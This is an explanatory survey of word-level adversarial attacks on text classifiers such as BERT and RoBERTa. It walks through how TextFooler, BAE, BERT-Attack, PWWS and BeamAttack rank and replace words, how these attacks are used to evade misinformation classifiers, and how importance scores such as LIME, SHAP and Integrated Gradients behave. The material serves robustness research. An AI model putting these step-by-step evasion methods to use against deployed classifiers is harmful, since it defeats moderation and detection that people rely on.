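# Word-level adversarial edits to text classifiers and how they shift token importance scores

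## What are word-level adversarial edits and token importance scores?

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, and gives each label a probability. A word-level adversarial edit replaces, inserts or removes a few whole words to change the classifier's label while keeping the text similar to the original by some stated measure. Importance scores rate how much each word contributed to a prediction. Researchers compute them before and after an edit to infer which words the classifier relies on.

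Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues (2023) give an example from film reviews in *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning*. A classifier labels the text "offers that rare combination of entertainment and education" positive, with a probability that rounds to 100%. When "offers" is replaced with "prescribes" and "rare" with "sparse", the classifier labels the text negative, again at 100%. The example comes from TextAttack, an open-source library for running such attacks that Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) presented in a paper of the same name. Devabhakthini and colleagues write that the meaning has not changed, but researchers dispute how often that is true of such edits. In this example, changing "rare" to "sparse" turns praise into something closer to a complaint, and "prescribes" is not a verb normally used of films.

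### From tokens to a label

A classifier does not work on words directly. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are either words or pieces of words (subwords), and each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The network combines the embeddings and computes one raw score per label, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

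$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The predicted label is the one with the highest probability. In a two-label task, an edit that lowers that label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore changes the prediction, as does one that lowers it from 1 to 0.

With two labels, only the difference $z$ between the logits matters, and the probability of the positive label is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. As an invented example, suppose a sentiment model gives "clever" a weight of +2.0, "dull" −1.2, "ending" −0.1 and every other word 0, and adds up the weights of the words in a text to get $z$. For "A clever film with a dull ending", the total is 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, which gives a positive probability of 0.668. A text with none of the three words has a total of 0 and a probability of 0.5. In a real classifier, a word's effect depends on its neighbours. This model has no such interactions, so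 importance scores can be checked against its weights.

### What counts as an adversarial example

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where a tiny amount of added noise can make a classifier label a picture of a pig as an airliner. The two pictures look identical to a person. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out that text has no exact counterpart, because two texts that a reader cannot tell apart are the same text. A definition for text has to fall back on similarity. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, define $x'$ as an adversarial example for the text $x$ and the classifier $f$ if

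$$S(x, x') \ge \theta \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \ne f(x')$$

where $S$ is a similarity measure and $\theta$ a threshold. The experimenter chooses both. Manna and Sett themselves lowered one threshold, the minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of a word and its replacement, from 0.7 to 0.5 after they noticed discrepancies with the stock settings. A replacement with a similarity of 0.6 is acceptable under one setting and not under the other. Nor does the definition mention a human reader. A text can pass the threshold and still mean something else, in which case the new label may even be the right one.

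A TextAttack tutorial shows what happens without a constraint on meaning. It attacks a news classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, by replacing words with "banana". The classifier labels the headline "Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI" as science and technology at 93%, but labels "banana invests $1 billion in OpenAI" as business at 100%. This label flip would count as an adversarial example if $S$ counts changed words, since only one word differs, but it should not if $S$ measures meaning.

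Researchers usually summarize an attack by its success rate, the share of attacked texts whose label it flips. Most experiments attack only texts that the target model, the classifier under attack, labels correctly before any edits. TextAttack documents one run on 200 film reviews, 43 of which the model initially mislabeled. The attack flipped 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 reviews correctly labeled, so the model's accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

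### Kinds of edit and kinds of access

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates edits of different sizes with the sentence "The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it!" A character-level edit changes "fantastic" to "f4ntastic". A word-level edit changes "movie" to "film", and a phrase-level edit changes it to "cinematic experience". All three keep the structure of the sentence, which a paraphrase model may change. A spellchecker can undo many misspellings before the text reaches the classifier, but it has nothing to correct when an attack replaces one correctly spelled word with another. The attacker must instead find a word that fits. Roth and colleagues note that synonym lists often miss the sense a word has in the text, so the replacement reads strangely. Replacing "offers" with "prescribes" may be an example.

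Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A black-box attacker can send texts to the target model but sees only its outputs. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. HotFlip, a white-box attack, uses the gradient to pick a replacement. In a demonstration in *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), it changed "I would recommend it to anyone" at the end of a positive review to "I would recommend it to inadequate", and the prediction became negative. A black-box attacker has to find edits by trial. The banana attack averaged 934 queries per text on ten news stories with a mean length of 63 words.

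The same division applies to importance scores, which many attacks use to decide which words to change first. Deletion, LIME and the general form of SHAP need only a model's outputs, while gradient methods and attention weights require access to its internals.

### What a score refers to

An attribution method computes token importance scores, each for a particular label. A positive score normally means that the token raised the probability (or the logit) of that label, and a negative score means that the token lowered it. In a two-label task, a word that counts for "positive" counts equally against "negative", so switching the label being explained reverses all the signs. An analyst who always explains the predicted label makes that switch, perhaps without noticing, whenever an edit changes the prediction.

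A score also needs a point of comparison, since a word contributes something only relative to a text in which it is absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all describe a prediction by the same kind of sum:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of tokens, $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is the token's score, and $\phi_0$ is the output for the baseline, an input that represents the absence of all tokens. The methods differ in how they compute the $\phi_i$ and in what they substitute for an absent token.

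### Deletion

The most direct method takes the word out. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability of label $y$ for text $x$, the deletion score of word $i$ is

$$d_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x \text{ without word } i)$$

In the toy model, deleting "clever" lowers the total to −1.3 and the probability of the positive class from 0.668 to 0.214, so the deletion score of "clever" is 0.668 − 0.214 = 0.454. Deleting "dull" raises the probability to 0.870, so its score is −0.202. "Ending" has a score of −0.022, and "film" has a score of 0.

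Some researchers replace the word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. Manna and Sett delete the word in their word-level attack and replace it with a marker for unknown words in their character-level attack. The classifier receives a different text under each method, so the word's importance score can differ too.

Deletion tests one word at a time, so its scores are misleading when the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either is enough for a positive label. Removing one changes almost nothing, so both words get a score near zero. Deletion can also give too much credit. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f = x_1 x_2$ as an example of an interaction. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, setting either input to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input gets a score of 1 even though the total output is only 1. Sundararajan, Taly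 and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn of another problem: the model's score may drop simply because the altered input resembles nothing in the training data. They were discussing images, but the same could happen with a sentence that is missing a word.

### Gradient, and gradient times input

A gradient score measures how strongly the output reacts to a very small change in a token's embedding. An embedding typically has hundreds of components, and so does its gradient, which leaves the analyst to boil them down to one number. Wallace and colleagues take the length of the gradient vector (the L2 norm):

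$$g_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $L$ is the loss, a measure of error that they compute as if the model's own prediction were correct. A length is never negative, so this score is unsigned. It measures sensitivity and carries no information about direction. The input for each word in the toy model is simply 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and the gradients of the total are the weights. Without their signs they are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1, and "dull" looks like a major reason for the positive label.

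Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each component of the embedding by the matching component of the gradient and adds up the products, $e_i \cdot \partial f / \partial e_i$. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this to how practitioners routinely multiply a linear model's coefficients by the feature values. The toy scores are now +2.0, −1.2 and −0.1. The multiplication also gives a score of 0 to words that are not in the text. In "A film with a dull ending", the gradient for "clever" is still 2.0, but its input is 0, so the product is 0.

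Both scores can fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero even though the input alone produced the output. The toy model has the same problem on the probability scale, where the gradient for each word is its weight times $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.668$ that factor is 0.222. If the total were 7 instead of 0.7, the probability would be 0.999 and the factor 0.0009, so every score would be close to zero. This matters most for texts that a classifier labels with near certainty, like the one at the start of this section. Taking the gradient of the logit solves the problem for the toy model, but not for a network with flat regions of its own.

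### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with those flat regions. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

A computer approximates the integral by a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5%, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Adding up the results for all components of a token's embedding gives that token a signed score.

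The scores have a property called completeness, which means they sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. In the toy model, the probability rises from 0.5 for the baseline, where all words are absent, to 0.668 for the text. Integrated Gradients divides that 0.168 increase into +0.481 for "clever", −0.288 for "dull" and −0.024 for "ending".

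The usual baseline for text is a sequence of all-zero embeddings, which no real text has. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. Two baselines can give different scores without either set being wrong. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate scores of ½ and ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1, 0), because only the second input changes on the path from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

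In a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, the method attributed the prediction of a numeric answer to "how many", as it should. It also showed that the name "charles" was a trigger for yes-or-no questions, which accuracy figures would not have shown. Comparing papers requires care because the toolkit by Wallace and colleagues also reduces Integrated Gradients to a vector length, which removes the sign from its scores.

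### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats the classifier as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to explain a single prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of that text. For text this means making many copies with random words missing, asking the classifier for its probability on each copy, and fitting a linear model to the answers:

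$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{z} \pi(z) \left( f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i \right)^2$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and LIME usually restricts the fit to a few words. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores, and they are signed. For a review containing "its so clever you want to hate it", Devabhakthini and colleagues report a LIME score of 0.36 for "clever" in favour of the positive label.

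*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a well-known use of the method on a model that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model's test accuracy was 92.4%, but the explanations exposed a quirk of the dataset that made the task much easier than it would be elsewhere.

LIME samples altered copies of a text at random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. Scores from one run before an edit and one run after it will differ somewhat even if the edit had no effect, and repeated runs are needed to measure how much of the difference comes from sampling.

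### SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The tokens are the players. A function $v(S)$ gives the output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, and the Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

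where $N$ is the set of all $d$ tokens. In words, SHAP adds the tokens one by one in every possible order and averages the change that token $i$ makes when its turn comes. The toy model has six orders for its three weighted words. In two of them "clever" comes first and lifts the positive probability from 0.5 to 0.881. In two it comes last and lifts it from 0.214 to 0.668. It adds 0.458 when it follows only "dull" and 0.395 when it follows only "ending". The average is 0.421. The scores are signed and complete, like those of Integrated Gradients.

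Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for all $2^d$ sets of tokens, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, the version for black-box models, samples sets instead and fits the same linear form as LIME, with weights that would yield the exact Shapley values if it used every set. The meaning of "absent" remains open. When features depend on each other, as words in a sentence do, filling the gap from a fixed reference gives different Shapley values than filling it with whatever usually goes with the remaining words.

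The toy scores for the probability of the positive label compare as follows. The sums use unrounded scores.

| Method | clever | dull | ending | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.454 | −0.202 | −0.022 | 0.231 |
| Gradient (length only) | 0.443 | 0.266 | 0.022 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.443 | −0.266 | −0.022 | 0.155 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | −0.288 | −0.024 | 0.168 |
| SHAP | 0.421 | −0.232 | −0.020 | 0.168 |

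Even for a model this simple, the score of "dull" is over 40% larger under Integrated Gradients than under deletion, though the methods rank the words in the same order by size. With real models, the order often differs too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Attention weights

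Many current classifiers use attention, a mechanism that lets the representation of each token draw on the others. For token $i$ the network computes a weight for every token $j$,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m}}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $m$ that the network derives from the two tokens. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and people often display them as a heat map over the text. They are unsigned: a large weight on "dull" is compatible with "dull" pushing the prediction either way. A network also computes many sets of weights, in several layers and several parallel "heads", and the analyst has to decide which to show or how to average them. Sundararajan and colleagues object that attention is only one of the routes by which a token can influence the output. In the recurrent networks they had in mind, information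 also travels through the memory cell and the recurrent state, and a map of attention leaves those out.

### From subword scores to word scores

Gradient methods and attention produce one score per token, but the edits change whole words, so the scores of a split word have to be combined. Suppose a tokeniser splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of −0.10, −0.25 and +0.05. The word scores −0.30 if the analyst adds the pieces and −0.10 if they average them. Adding is the natural choice for Integrated Gradients and SHAP because it preserves the total. With unsigned scores, adding inflates the scores of words that the tokeniser cuts into many pieces. Deletion and LIME need no combining as long as the experimenter removes whole words.

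An edit can also change the number of pieces, for instance when a rare synonym made of three pieces replaces a common word made of one. Manna and Sett found that adversarial edits often do this. The two lists of scores then have different lengths, so the standard correlation measures cannot compare them.

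## How does an attack choose which words to change and what to put in their place?

A text of $W$ words with $T$ possible replacements for each word has $(T+1)^W - 1$ edited versions. With 50 replacements per word, "A clever film with a dull ending" has almost 900 billion. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) use this formula in *Searching for a Search Method* to explain why an attack cannot try every version. Most attacks therefore rank the words by importance and focus on the highest-ranked ones.

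Yoo and colleagues divide an attack into four parts. The goal function defines success, which here means a wrong label. The transformation produces edited texts, for example by replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints rule out edits that change too much, such as a replacement that turns a noun into a verb. The search algorithm determines which edits to try and in what order. The usual score for comparing edits that have not yet flipped the label is $1 - p_y(x')$, where $p_y(x')$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label $y$ for the edited text $x'$. An edit that lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.70 therefore counts as progress.

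A plain greedy search tries every allowed replacement at every position, keeps the best edit, and repeats the process on the edited text. For a text of $W$ words with up to $T$ replacements per word, the number of queries to the target model grows with $W^2T$, so doubling the length of the text can quadruple the number of queries. If the attack ranks the words once and works down the list, the number grows only with $WT$. Beam search uses more queries than either because it keeps several of the best edited texts at each step and extends all of them.

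### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later papers often use as the attack to beat. It is a black-box attack that needs the target model's probabilities as well as its labels. It proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, query the target model, and compute the word's importance from the change in the probabilities.
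2. Sort the words by importance and drop stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the first word on the list, look up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors, and keep those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors, rates the new text as too different.
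6. Query the target model on the texts that are left. If any of them flips the label, return the one most similar to the original.
7. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without a flip. In step 1, the importance of word $i$ is

$$I_i = \begin{cases} p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i}) & \text{if the label stays } y \\[4pt] \left[p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})\right] + \left[p_{y'}(x_{\setminus i}) - p_{y'}(x)\right] & \text{if the label becomes } y' \end{cases}$$

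where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. The first case is the ordinary deletion score. The second adds the new label's gain in probability when the deletion alone flips the label.

In the toy model, "clever" has a deletion score of 0.454. Deleting it also flips the label to negative and raises the probability of that label by 0.454, so TextFooler gives "clever" a score of 0.454 + 0.454 = 0.908. Deleting any other word doesn't flip the label, so the other words keep their deletion scores, which are all zero or negative. TextFooler therefore starts with "clever".

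Suppose the word vectors yield two candidates, "smart" and "ingenious", which the model weights at +1.5 and +0.3. A low weight for "ingenious" is plausible if the word was rare in the training reviews. Substituting "smart" gives a total of 0.2 and a positive probability of 0.550, so the label stays positive. Substituting "ingenious" lowers the total to 0.3 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −1.0 and the positive probability to 0.269, which flips the label. The attack returns "A ingenious film with a dull ending", with the wrong article, because it replaces only one word. If "smart" had been the only candidate, TextFooler would have kept it and moved on to "film".

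The extra term doubles the score of "clever" but does not change how the words rank. With two labels, a deletion that flips the label takes the correct label's probability below 0.5, and any other deletion leaves it at 0.5 or above, so the flipping deletion always causes the larger fall. The term can change the ranking only with three or more labels. Suppose the probabilities of three news topics are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Deleting one word changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and deleting another changes them to 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. The second word has the higher deletion score (0.08 against 0.05), but deleting the first flips the label, which raises its TextFooler score to 0.10 and ranks it first.

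TextFooler computes all these scores on the original text and does not update them after an edit. The ranking can become outdated if a word's importance depends on another word that the attack has already replaced.

### Other ways to rank the words

Many attacks mask a word instead of deleting it, which preserves its position in the sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack built on BERT that replaces a word with BERT's mask token and measures how far the correct label's logit falls. In the toy model, that fall equals the word's weight, which is 2.0 for "clever".

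Deletion and masking both measure the effect of removing a word, but an attack replaces the word, and even a very important word may have no replacement that helps. Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) accounts for this. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, PWWS multiplies the change from replacing a word with an unknown-word token by the largest gain from any of the word's synonyms. For "clever", the first factor is 0.454 and the gain from "ingenious" is 0.668 − 0.269 = 0.399, which gives 0.181. If its only synonym had a weight of +1.9, the gain would be 0.022 and the product 0.010. In a longer review with more replaceable words, "clever" would then rank lower. However, PWWS has to try every word's synonyms before it can rank the words.

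White-box attackers can rank words by the length of the gradient, which they get for all words at once. Because length has no sign, this method ranks "dull" second in the toy example, while deletion ranks it last. Changing "dull" can still flip the label, however. If "tedious" has a weight of −2.0, replacing "dull" with it gives a total of −0.1 and a positive probability of 0.475, so this edit would flip the label too. Ranking by deletion puts words that support the current label first and words that count against it last, even when replacing one of the latter with a stronger synonym would flip the label. White-box attackers can also rank words by attention weights, which researchers have tried on German text.

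Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, deal with the problem of outdated rankings by recomputing the scores after every edit. They score a word by the fall in probability when an unknown word takes its place. Their way of choosing the synonym is also different. A classifier first turns the text into a vector $v$ and then assigns the label according to where $v$ lies. The attack estimates $b$, the nearest point at which the label would change, and scores each synonym by how far it moves the vector in that direction:

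$$z = (v' - v) \cdot \frac{b - v}{\lVert b - v \rVert}$$

where $v'$ is the vector of the text with the synonym. In one negative film review, the attack replaced "boredom" with "ennui", "save" with "preserve" and "unfortunately" with "regrettably". The probability of the negative label fell from 84% to 77%, then to 63% and finally to 43%, at which point the label became positive. A news story needed only one edit: when "slayer" replaced "killer", the probability of the world-news label fell from 98% to under 2%, and the classifier labeled the story as sports.

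LIME can also supply the ranking. *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024) used it in BeamAttack, an entry in a competition to fool misinformation classifiers. In principle, LIME handles words that can stand in for each other better than deletion does, but by default it queries the classifier on 5,000 altered copies of each text. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut this to 500 and saw no loss in performance, though they warn that performance may drop on longer texts. The news articles in one of their datasets average 314 words, so 500 copies is fewer than two per word. Masking each word once would take 314 queries for an article of that length, and only about 22 for the short passages in their propaganda dataset.

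The results for LIME are mixed. A follow-up paper by Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, lists the settings for 15 combinations of dataset and target model. They used LIME in three of them (BERT on fact-checking, and both BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on news articles) and BERT-Attack's logit ranking in the other twelve. This is weak evidence for either method, because they made the choice on samples of 10 to 50 texts and, where LIME was only slightly better, used the logit ranking, which needs less computation.

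### What ranking is worth

Yoo and colleagues compared rankings while holding the replacements and constraints fixed, which earlier papers had often failed to do. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on two sets of reviews and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table below shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, the longest texts in the comparison, with the average number of queries per successful attack. The first pair of columns covers attacks that draw replacements from word vectors, and the second covers attacks that draw them from HowNet, a knowledge base that breaks word meanings into smaller units.

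| Search | Success, word vectors | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2% | 55 | 77.6% | 189 |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Unknown-token ranking | 33.2% | 187 | 92.3% | 344 |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% | 259 | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Greedy, no fixed ranking | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, 8 texts kept | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |

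With word vectors, ranking by deletion raises the success rate by less than four percentage points over a random order and triples the number of queries. With HowNet, the gap is almost 20 points. On shorter texts, the gap can disappear. For BERT on single-sentence film reviews with word vectors, a random order succeeded 17.6% of the time and deletion 17.0%. The source of the replacements matters much more than the ranking. Switching from word vectors to HowNet raises deletion's success rate from 33.7% to 91.9%. The word-vector setting also requires a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the old word and the new one, while the HowNet setting does not.

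Jin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they limited the attack differently. They held the share of changed words constant and had TextFooler pick words at random. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on film reviews and from 12.5% to 80.8% on news, so the attack was far weaker. Yoo and colleagues instead let the attack continue until it had either flipped the label or tried every word. A random order can often flip the label eventually, but it needs more edits. On the Yelp reviews that every method flipped with HowNet, the random order changed 7.5% of the words, deletion 5.1%, PWWS 3.1% and the greedy search 2.5%.

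An ablation by Li and colleagues fits this reading. They ran BERT-Attack on sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, where BERT's accuracy is 85.1% without an attack. Accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, to 20.2% when it started with random words, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important. Even this last order flipped most labels. The share of words changed was 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0% for the three orders, respectively.

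Ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with unknown tokens takes one query per word before the first edit, so gradient and random orders do better at first when queries are tightly limited. With more queries, these black-box rankings catch up, and Yoo and colleagues found that they did at least as well as the gradient in 12 of 15 comparisons. They also found that PWWS used more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of the 15 and had a lower success rate on average. They recommend ranking the words when texts are long or time is short, and otherwise using beam search or particle swarm optimization, which improves a whole population of edited texts at once.

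### Synonym lists and word vectors

The oldest source of replacements is a dictionary of synonyms. Meng and Wattenhofer's attack takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. People compiled WordNet by hand, so the words it lists as synonyms usually do share at least one meaning.

Word vectors cover more words and let the attacker set a similarity threshold. Ordinary vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so "good" and "bad" end up near each other. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues made in 2016 by adjusting existing vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. But each word has the same vector in every sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a lookup may return "broke" because "poor" can also mean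 short of money. Jin and colleagues report a similar error, in which "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

The sentence encoder in step 5 is there to catch such errors. Without it, TextFooler changed "expressive" to "diction" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive". With it, the replacement was "affective", which is better but still not what an English speaker would write. As one would expect when more edits are permitted, the attack was also somewhat stronger and needed less computation without the encoder. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%.

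### Masked language models

A masked language model predicts words from their context, so its suggestions fit the whole sentence. BAE (BERT-based adversarial examples) ranks words by deleting each in turn, as TextFooler does. It then masks a word and uses BERT to predict the 50 most probable words for the gap. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that lower the sentence similarity below 0.8. Like TextFooler, it stops if any replacement flips the label, choosing the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label and moves to the next word.

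Fluent proposals can still have the wrong meaning. If the mask hides "good" in "the food was good", the remaining words do not show whether the writer liked the food. "Bad" fits the gap as well as "great" because both words appear in similar sentences in BERT's training data. The attack's selection step makes this problem worse because it favors words that lower the probability of the correct label, and antonyms are among the most effective words for doing this to a sentiment classifier. When an antonym changes the label, the new label is correct for the edited sentence, so the attack has not exposed an error in the classifier.

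BERT-Attack reduces the risk of changing a sentence's meaning by leaving the original word in place when BERT generates replacements. In Li and colleagues' example, "I like the cat", "dog" is just as likely as "cat" when "cat" is masked, but BERT's proposals stay closer to "cat" when the word is left in. One pass of the model also yields proposals for every position, whereas BAE needs a new pass for each word. The proposals can still include antonyms, so for sentiment tasks BERT-Attack filters them with a dictionary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that antonyms and irrelevant words can still get through.

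BeamAttack has no such filter and can produce nonsense. It masks words, takes proposals from RoBERTa and runs a beam search over them. At each step it extends each of $k$ edited texts with $b$ proposals, tests the $k \times b$ results, and keeps the $k$ that lower the original label's probability the most. It may also keep a word unchanged or remove it. When at least $h$ texts have flipped the label, it returns the one that an automatic measure rates closest in meaning to the original. Fazla and colleagues found that it had changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". It used "advertisement" as a replacement in 488 cases and "facts" in 559. They explain that the search picks whichever proposal changes the output most, whether or not it makes sense. The wide search also requires many more queries. On rumours from Twitter with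 BERT as the target, BeamAttack averaged 10,619 queries per text, compared with 657 for TextFooler and 774 for BERT-Attack.

#### Inserting a word

A masked language model can also add words, which a list of synonyms cannot. BAE puts a mask directly before or after an important word and fills it in. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions of the attack: replacement only, insertion only, either replacement or insertion at each word, and replacement followed by insertion. In one example, the last version changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. The edited review is no less favourable and both added words are compliments, so the words alone do not easily explain the new label.

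Insertion was more useful to the attacker than replacement. For BERT on film reviews, 24.3% of the test texts withstood replacement alone but not an attack that could use either method. For insertion alone, the figure was 12.9%. Insertion also leaves every original word in the text, which keeps automatic similarity scores high. However, it makes importance scores before and after the edit harder to compare, because the new word has no earlier score.

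#### Words in several pieces

BERT fills each mask with a single token, so BAE cannot propose a word that BERT's tokeniser splits into pieces. BERT-Attack has a related difficulty when the word it is replacing is split. If that word has $t$ pieces and BERT makes $K$ proposals for each, there are $K^t$ combinations, or 125,000 for three pieces with 50 proposals each. Most of these combinations are not words, so BERT-Attack uses BERT again to rate how plausible each one is and keeps the best $K$.

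Li and colleagues tested whether changing words that the tokenizer splits into pieces helps the attack. On Yelp, BERT's accuracy under attack was 5.1% when the attack could change these words and 7.1% when it skipped them. The difference is small, probably because most words have only one piece, so the attack can usually find another word to change. Skipping split words would leave it fewer options in texts with many long or rare words.

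### How people choose words

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, studied how people approach the same task. In an earlier study, 43 crowdworkers had tried to flip a RoBERTa classifier's labels for film reviews, producing 170 edited texts. They replaced words one at a time and could see how the classifier responded. The interface highlighted each word according to how much its deletion would change the classifier's confidence. The analysis covers only texts whose sentiment other crowdworkers judged unchanged.

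Attacks succeeded more often when the replaced words had higher average deletion scores, but the correlation was modest ($r = 0.26$, or about 7% of the variation in success). For single edits, the correlation between a word's score and the resulting fall in confidence was only 0.12. A deletion score does not measure the effect of a particular replacement, which PWWS tries to take into account. The order in which people picked words was almost uncorrelated with the scores ($r = -0.05$), even though the scores were on the screen. Mozes and colleagues cannot tell whether the workers used the highlighting, so the study does not show which words people would choose without it.

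People differed from automatic attacks more in the replacements they chose than in the words they changed. All attacks tend to substitute rarer words, such as "galling" for "annoying", but TextFooler's replacements were typically about 12 times rarer than the originals in the classifier's training data, while people's were less than twice as rare. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every automatic attack but one. The average cosine distance between the old and new words was 0.47 for people, 0.57 for TextFooler and 0.69 for BAE. The exception was a genetic algorithm, at 0.44, which takes its candidates from the same counter-fitted vectors that Mozes and colleagues used to measure the distances.

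BAE often replaced opinion words with neutral ones, while people replaced them with other opinion words. According to a standard word list, 16.5% of the words BAE replaced carried sentiment, but only 4.3% of its substitutes did. For people, the figures were 22.9% and 20.7%. Removing an opinion word may well flip a sentiment label, but it also weakens the claim that the text means the same as before.

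People needed 10.9 queries per text, while SememePSO, an attack that combines HowNet with particle swarm optimization, needed about 140,000 queries per successful example on the same kind of review. People know which words fit before trying them, so they avoid the many unsuitable words that an automatic attack has to generate and test.

### Evolutionary and transfer-based attacks in 2026

Two attacks from 2026 each change a different step of the usual scheme. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, which does not rank the words. It is a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of solutions and combines the better ones. Each solution is a list of edits, such as "replace word 2 with *apples*". The attack starts with solutions of up to five random edits and prefers those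 that bring the classifier closest to a wrong label. It combines two solutions by copying each of their edits with probability one half, then adds a new edit at a randomly chosen word. This lets it find edits that work only together, which a search that goes down a ranked list one word at a time may miss.

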